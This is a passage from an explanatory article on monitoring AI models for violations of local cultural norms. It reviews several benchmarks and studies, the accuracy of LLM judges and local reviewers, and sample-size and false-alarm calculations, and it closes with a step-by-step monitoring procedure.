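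The interactional context matters most for monitoring. An assistant doesn't eat, so it can violate the Egyptian custom about leaving food on a plate only by giving bad advice. But if it asks about a user's salary, it can itself break a Canadian norm against raising someone's personal wealth uninvited, and a monitor that checks only advice would miss that.

In the detection method, a program writes test prompts for each norm, and the model under test answers them. One LLM judge then picks out the norms relevant to each prompt, and a second judge decides whether the answer violates any of them. Cheng and colleagues used 40 prompts per norm. They combined four kinds of request, such as asking for a recommendation, with five ways of involving the norm, and wrote each combination once with the country's name and once without it.

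Three models were tested in May and June 2025 using the norms from NormAd. The table gives the share of answers that the judge called violations.

| Model | Advice, no country | Advice, country named | Model's own manners, no country | Model's own manners, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

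Rates were lower for Western countries such as Sweden and New Zealand than for China and South Korea. Naming the country helped only Gemini and slightly lowered the scores for Claude's advice.

Users would see different rates from these, because some prompts deliberately encouraged a violation, others had nothing to do with the norm, and real conversations contain a different mixture. Cheng and colleagues also leave checking the judges against human experts to later work, so a difference between two models could come partly from how the judges respond to their styles.

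Under the judge's instructions, a reply counts as a violation if it encourages, validates or justifies the user's breach of a norm, even if the user disagrees with that norm. An assistant that told an Egyptian she was free to finish her dinner would probably fail. A developer who wants to leave such choices to users would have to rewrite that instruction, which would change the violation rates.

The last two steps need only a prompt and a reply, so a developer could run them on real conversations. The monitor could then find only mismatches that involve norms on the list.

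### Comparing a model with itself across languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, starts from real conversations and needs no list of norms. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job. The sample was split evenly across three Claude models and the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

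The study describes conversations by the values Claude expresses in them. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) had found 3,307 such values in earlier conversations, including "helpfulness" and "historical accuracy". Anthropic's researchers grouped these by hand into 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in each of the study's conversations, so that no person had to read private messages.

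A statistical method next looked for values that tend to appear together. Replies that show warmth are often encouraging too, and less often rigorous. In simplified form, each resulting axis is a weighted sum,

position = Σ *w*ᵥ*x*ᵥ,

where *x*ᵥ is 1 if value *v* is present and 0 if it isn't, and *w*ᵥ is its weight. If warmth and encouragement have positive weights and rigour and accuracy have negative ones, a comforting reply lands at one end and a list of corrections at the other. Anthropic kept four axes and adjusted for each conversation's task, topic and the values the user had expressed.

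| Axis | Leaned towards the first | Leaned towards the second |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

"Execution" here means giving a polished, confident answer instead of dwelling on uncertainty. Given the adjustments, the warmth in Hindi can't be explained simply by Hindi speakers asking more personal questions.

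The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes this as a share of the variation that remains, presumably after those adjustments. Either way, most of the variation between conversations lies outside the axes, so Claude could accept every ritual offer in Persian without a noticeable change on any of them.

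A model can respond differently in two languages without there being a mismatch. In Anthropic's own example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and the Hindi speaker gets the warmer reply. If Hindi speakers expect gentle criticism and recognize faint praise as a sign of doubt, both users may reach the same view of the plan. If they don't, the Hindi speaker may invest in a bad business. The scores on the axes would be the same in both cases. There can also be a mismatch when the two languages score equally, since the same tone can seem friendly in one language and cold in another.

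Anthropic doesn't know how much of the variation between languages is desirable, and notes that finding out would require the views of people who speak them. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, or its training may have worked less well in languages with less text. Arabic conversations can also come from different countries, such as Morocco and Iraq, so averaging them could hide a problem that occurs in only one country.

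The labels are another possible source of error. Human reviewers found that the earlier study's value labels accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time, but that study used older Claude models. If Claude recognises politeness more readily in Hindi than in Russian, some of the difference could come from the labelling.

The method works well for showing developers where to look for a mismatch. Huang and colleagues also had a model record whether Claude supported, reframed or resisted the user's values, and found strong resistance in 3% of conversations. A developer could use the same labels to find a country whose users Claude keeps correcting about family duties, then ask people there whether Claude or the users are right.

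### Customs hidden in ordinary tasks

Users rarely ask whether something is rude. More often they ask for help with a task, such as planning a party, and mention a detail that could cause offence. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such details in ten countries. In one scenario, a user in Türkiye mentions in passing a plan that involves throwing bread away, which many people there consider disrespectful. The test also covers customs about chrysanthemums, which signify death in France, and about writing names in red ink in South Korea.

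Language models found the customs by searching the web and wrote the scenarios in the local language. Two native speakers per country, who had each lived there for at least 15 years, then chose the best. This gave 20 customs or laws per country and five scenarios for each.

When the user raised the plan in a short, separate message, the ten leading models recognised the problem 83% of the time on average. Every model did worse when the same plan was a detail in a larger task, and the average fell to 50%. Qiu and colleagues' shopping agents overlooked the clock in a similar way. A developer who tests only with direct questions will overestimate how well the assistant performs in use.

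Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 76% of the hidden problems, Claude Opus 4.6 73%, GPT-5.4 64% and Llama 4 Maverick only 12%. The averages by country ranged from 70% for the United States to 38% for India, but each country had its own scenarios, so the Indian ones may just have been harder. Models detected more problems in English than in the non-European languages, but fewer than in the other European languages. Models built for a particular country mostly scored below 15%, so a locally developed model may still miss violations of local norms.

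The score counts only explicit recognition of a problem, so a model that suggested roses instead of chrysanthemums without saying why would probably get no credit. Every scenario also contains a problem, so a model that warned about everything would score 100%. A developer would need to add harmless requests, as Qiu and colleagues did, to see how often the model warns unnecessarily.

### An agent in a simulated town

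Agents add a further problem, because they act over a whole day and deal with people other than the user. *LiveCultureBench* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) places models in a simulated town whose 1,000 residents reflect the mix of ages, jobs and nationalities in Melbourne's census. The model under test plays one resident with a list of errands. Other models play the people it meets and try to tempt it into breaking norms. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro, checks each action against norms for the kind of place where it happens and for the resident's nationality.

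The table shows two of the nine models. A score of 1 would mean keeping every norm or finishing every errand.

| Cultures among the people met | Gemini 2.5 Pro, norms | Gemini 2.5 Pro, errands | Llama 3 70B, norms | Llama 3 70B, errands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that the models often put the task ahead of good manners. A company that tracked only completed errands would see little change as the people around the agent became more mixed, even though the agent was breaking more norms.

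The scoring may account for some of the drop. The judge applies the norms of the resident's own nationality, regardless of who else is present. A Greek resident who adapts to her Chinese and Irish colleagues may break a Greek norm without anyone minding. People adapt most in mixed company, so this scoring fits worst there. Pham and colleagues warn against treating the listed norms as the truth about how people in a culture behave.

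### Can a language model spot the violation?

All these methods rely on an LLM judge at some point, because paying people to read millions of conversations would be too expensive. Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues (2025), in *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know*, tested GPT-4o as a judge. They wrote eight short exchanges between colleagues, four with a norm violation and four without. In one, an employee asks for help with a presentation to make sure it fits her boss's vision, and the boss replies that this isn't necessary because people there come up with their own ideas. They then varied the speakers' ages, genders and nationalities to produce 512 versions.

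GPT-4o caught 92 of the 256 violations (36%) and wrongly flagged one of the 256 harmless exchanges, so it cleared 99.6% of the harmless ones. The paper reports that last figure as 98.9%, but 98.9% is the share of GPT-4o's flags that were right (92 of 93).

GPT-4o caught 36% of the violations overall, but 67% of those about rank and only 5% of those about uncertainty, such as telling a nervous colleague not to worry so much about pitching an unfinished idea. It caught none of the 32 violations between Indians and Mexicans, but this is weak evidence that it lacks knowledge of countries outside the West. India and Mexico were paired only in exchanges about uncertainty, and GPT-4o caught just six of all 128 violations of that kind, so it could easily have missed all of this pair's violations by chance.

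The researchers decided what counted as a violation using published scores of each country's attitudes to hierarchy and uncertainty. A German might see nothing wrong with being told not to worry. The influence of age and gender is more concerning, because neither was supposed to matter. GPT-4o detected 47% of violations between two men and 31% of those between a man and a woman.

Newer AI judges still miss many cultural and linguistic errors. In *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh helped mark these errors in 1,050 replies, and researchers asked newer models to find the same ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted themselves.

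The judges were better at finding wrong facts and bad grammar than details that just felt off. For example, one story set in Indonesia used the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. The six best judges did worst on missing context, where they found 19 to 31% of the errors. One judge, Gemma 4, found about 7 percentage points more of the subtle errors when it was given definitions and examples of them. An error counted only if all the native speakers who checked it agreed, so a native speaker may have agreed with some of the flags that were scored as false.

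Fluent wording may mislead an AI judge, just as courteous wording misled the politeness classifier in the taarof study. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator scored answers about the culture of the Igbo, a people of Nigeria. They agreed closely on the quality of the language (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on two other criteria (0.10 and 0.11). On those two, Gemini's average scores were about ten times the annotator's. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports very low agreement between people and an AI judge in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

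Judges do better when someone tells them which norm to look for. In Choi and colleagues' test, a judge given a particular custom to look for agreed with people on 88% of a sample of replies. One of Arif and colleagues' two judges, also given a particular custom, agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

### What local reviewers add

Local reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to list. But reviewers disagree with each other, more in some communities than in others. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities scored AI-generated stories about their own cultures. Agreement was 0.81 among Hausa reviewers and 0.33 among Xichangana reviewers, where 1 means perfect agreement.

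The Xichangana reviewers agreed that nearly all the stories were inadequate. Their agreement figure was still low because they differed on the details, and agreement statistics come out low when scores bunch together. A developer who discarded their ratings as unreliable would lose the clearest complaint in the study.

GPT-5.5's scores for the same stories correlated with the reviewers' at .70 for Hausa and .28 for AmaXhosa, so a model judge's good results in one community don't justify trusting it in another. Ayad and colleagues found that model judges agreed best with people in the countries where people agreed best with one another. A judge's low agreement with people in a country may therefore partly reflect disagreement among those people.

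Reviewers also tend to be young and educated. *JuICE* recruited mainly through universities and an online platform, and Choi and colleagues required reviewers to have a degree. It would be sensible to include older people when reviewing questions such as how to address a grandmother.

### How many conversations, and how many false alarms

Suppose an assistant violates a local norm in 4% of relevant conversations in one language and 8% in another. The number of conversations needed from each language to detect the difference is

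*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of seeing a real one. With rates of 0.04 and 0.08, this is 7.84 × 0.112 / 0.0016, or about 550 conversations per language.

That number is enough to compare one pair of languages. Twenty languages make 190 pairs, and nine or ten of those would look different by chance even if the assistant behaved identically in every language. A stricter threshold guards against this but raises the number needed to about 1,400 per language.

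The formula also assumes that the labels are right. Suppose 5% of replies violate a norm, and a judge catches 80% of the violations but wrongly flags 6% of the other replies. Out of 1,000 replies, the judge catches 40 of the 50 violations and wrongly flags 57 of the other 950. Only 40 of its 97 flags are right, or about 41%.

The next table repeats the calculation with error rates worked out from two of the tests above, again for 1,000 replies with 50 violations.

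| Judge | Violations caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40 | 57 | 41% |
| GPT-4o, from Weng and colleagues | 18 | 4 | 83% |
| Gemma, from Arif and colleagues | 48 | 199 | 19% |

The last two rows are rough. The GPT-4o figure depends on a single false alarm, and the Gemma figure comes from 105 human labels and counts advice that missed the custom as well as advice that broke it. The two rows still show why 86% agreement in a test doesn't rule out many false alarms in use. About 40% of the answers in that test were bad, so most flags were right, but bad answers are much rarer in ordinary conversations.

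A developer can correct the overall rate without knowing which flags are wrong. If the judge flags a share *f* of replies, catches a share *c* of violations and wrongly flags a share *b* of the rest, then

estimated violation rate = (*f* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*).

In the invented example, this is (0.097 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.06), which equals the true rate of 5%. The correction works only if *b* and *c* are right for that language. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies in Bengali and the developer assumes 6%, the formula will give about 10% when the true rate is 5%.

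The judge's errors also make differences between languages harder to detect. With this judge, true rates of 4% and 8% become flag rates of 9.0% and 11.9%, and telling those apart takes about 1,670 conversations per language instead of 550.

### A monitoring procedure

A developer could combine these methods in the following order.

1. Set the standard with people from each country. Write down which reactions count, what share of local people must object, and which limits apply everywhere.
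2. Sort conversations by where the advice will be used, which may differ from the user's language or home. Draw a random sample from each place, and add conversations in which users corrected the assistant or complained.
3. Have at least three local reviewers label part of the random sample before they see the judge's verdicts, and keep their disagreements on record.
4. Compare the judge with those labels separately for each language. Even 1,000 random conversations would contain only about 50 violations at a 5% rate, which pins down a catch rate of 80% to within about 11 points.
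5. Run the judge on a larger sample with the relevant norms supplied, and correct the rates for its errors.
6. Send the flagged replies to local reviewers, along with some that the judge passed. In the invented example, they would have to read about 90 of the passed replies to find one missed violation.
7. Test each confirmed mismatch again with no country named, with the country named, and with the norm stated, to see whether the model lacks the norm or fails to use it.
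8. After a fix, repeat the tests for other countries as well, and run everything again when the model changes.

The sixth step is tedious, but without it the developer would never learn about a kind of mistake that the judge always misses.

Even a careful version of this procedure can only detect problems that appear in the conversation. The Indonesian host thanks the assistant, opens the present in front of everyone, and learns only at the party that the advice was bad. When an agent haggles rudely over a bicycle, it offends the seller, who has no account and nowhere to complain. Privacy rules hide other cases. Huang and colleagues removed any feature that appeared in only one or a few conversations, which protects users but could also remove a small community's customs from the results.

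The share of users a system offends can fall because offended users leave. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users in a country keep getting advice they find insulting, and 60 of them stop using it. The next month, 40 of the remaining 940 users have the problem, so the rate has fallen from 10% to about 4% although the model hasn't changed. Comparing the share of new users who return in each country would give some warning, though people also leave because of the price or a faster competitor. To learn people's reasons, the developer would have to ask former users and some people who never started using the assistant.
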